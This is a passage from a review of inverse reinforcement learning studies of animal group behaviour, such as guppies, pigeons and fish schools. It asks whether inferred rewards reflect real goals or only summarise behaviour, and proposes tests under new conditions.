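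The first analysis assumes that $\bar p_{ij}$ is the same for all states, so it cancels and the probability of moving to state $j$ no longer depends on where the fish was. Apart from smoothing, the estimated cost of each state is therefore minus the logarithm of how often the fish were in it. If they were in one state three times as often as in another, the first state's cost is lower by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The conclusion about what guppies value restates the observation that their headings varied less around the group's average than around the direction of the shelter. A second analysis replaced the uniform $\bar p_{ij}$ with a broad random walk and gave similar costs.

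The estimated cost is lowest when the shelter is 35 to 55 degrees to the fish's right, which is hard to read as a preference. Schafer and Wikle point out that many guppies first crossed the tank to the left and then had to turn right, so the cost seems to reflect the route they took in this tank. In a mirror image of the tank, the cost would probably be lowest with the shelter to the fish's left, although the guppies' goals would be the same. Schafer and Wikle used all 26 trials to estimate the costs and report no test on unseen trials.

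### Other recent studies

*MA-UITD* applies its offline method to recordings of animals foraging together. It finds different rewards for leaders and followers, and these rewards depend on both location and the other animals. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies mice hunting crickets and learning a labyrinth. Its models let an animal's reward switch or change gradually over time, and they predicted actions left out of the fitting. Predicting such actions is a better test than most of the flocking studies offer, but the study does not involve a group whose members all respond to one another.

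Some work on fish schools doesn't infer a reward from real fish. Wälchli and colleagues learned from simulated fish, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* (2025) also studies artificial ones. *CBIL* (2025) imitates videos of real fish but uses hand-written rewards for particular patterns, including 10 points for reaching food.

Few studies have tested how group size affects reward learning. *Swarm Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Biological Systems* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests its method on 5, 10, 15 and 20 simulated agents and reports performance close to the expert's at each size. It doesn't report using a reward learned at one size to predict behaviour at another, and neither do the studies of pigeons and guppies.

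### A goal or a summary of behaviour?

A reward can fit an animal's behaviour without the animal trying to maximise it. Every behaviour fits some reward, such as one that assigns a high value to each action the animal took. The particles in the Vicsek experiment only average their neighbours' headings, yet IRL still found a reward for them.

Other kinds of model also produce the same movements. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2024), simulated animals act to reduce errors in their predictions of what they will sense, and realistic group motion follows without a fitted reward. Mann (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*, warns that many different rules can produce the same group-level pattern. Detailed tracks of individuals help only partly. When simulated animals circled in a ring, Mann could estimate how strongly they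 attracted and aligned with one another, but not the distance over which they interacted.

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) presents IRL as a way to find the mechanism behind recorded behaviour, which it distinguishes from describing that behaviour. *MA-UITD* suggests using inferred rewards to interpret recordings of brain activity. Such recordings could provide independent evidence for choosing between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. If the activity of dopamine neurons matched the prediction errors implied by one reward better than those implied by another, that would be a reason to prefer the first.

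A more modest defence is that a summary is useful if it predicts what animals do when conditions change, even if it doesn't describe what they want. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools* (2026) trained a virtual fish to lead a simulated school, then used it with live fish, which it guided towards a target when the visual conditions were suitable. The virtual fish's reward was written by hand, and the method needed only a good enough model of how real fish respond.

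Of the studies of recorded groups described here, only the one by Pinsler and colleagues tested a fitted reward under different conditions, by applying a reward learned from homing flights to free flight. Jha and colleagues tested on unseen actions from the same tasks. A simple test under new conditions for the guppies would be to move the shelter to another corner, or halve the number of fish, and predict their paths from the existing costs before filming them.

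Even a successful prediction of this kind might not show that the animals have a goal. Pinsler and colleagues' main features are for attraction, spacing and alignment, which traditional flocking rules also use, so a bird that followed such rules without planning could also fly sensibly in both settings. A test with a barrier would distinguish the two explanations better. Suppose a fish can see its shoal through a transparent U-shaped wall. A fish that only steers towards its neighbours will keep pressing against the wall, while one that is trying to reach them and can plan a route should first swim away from them to get round it.
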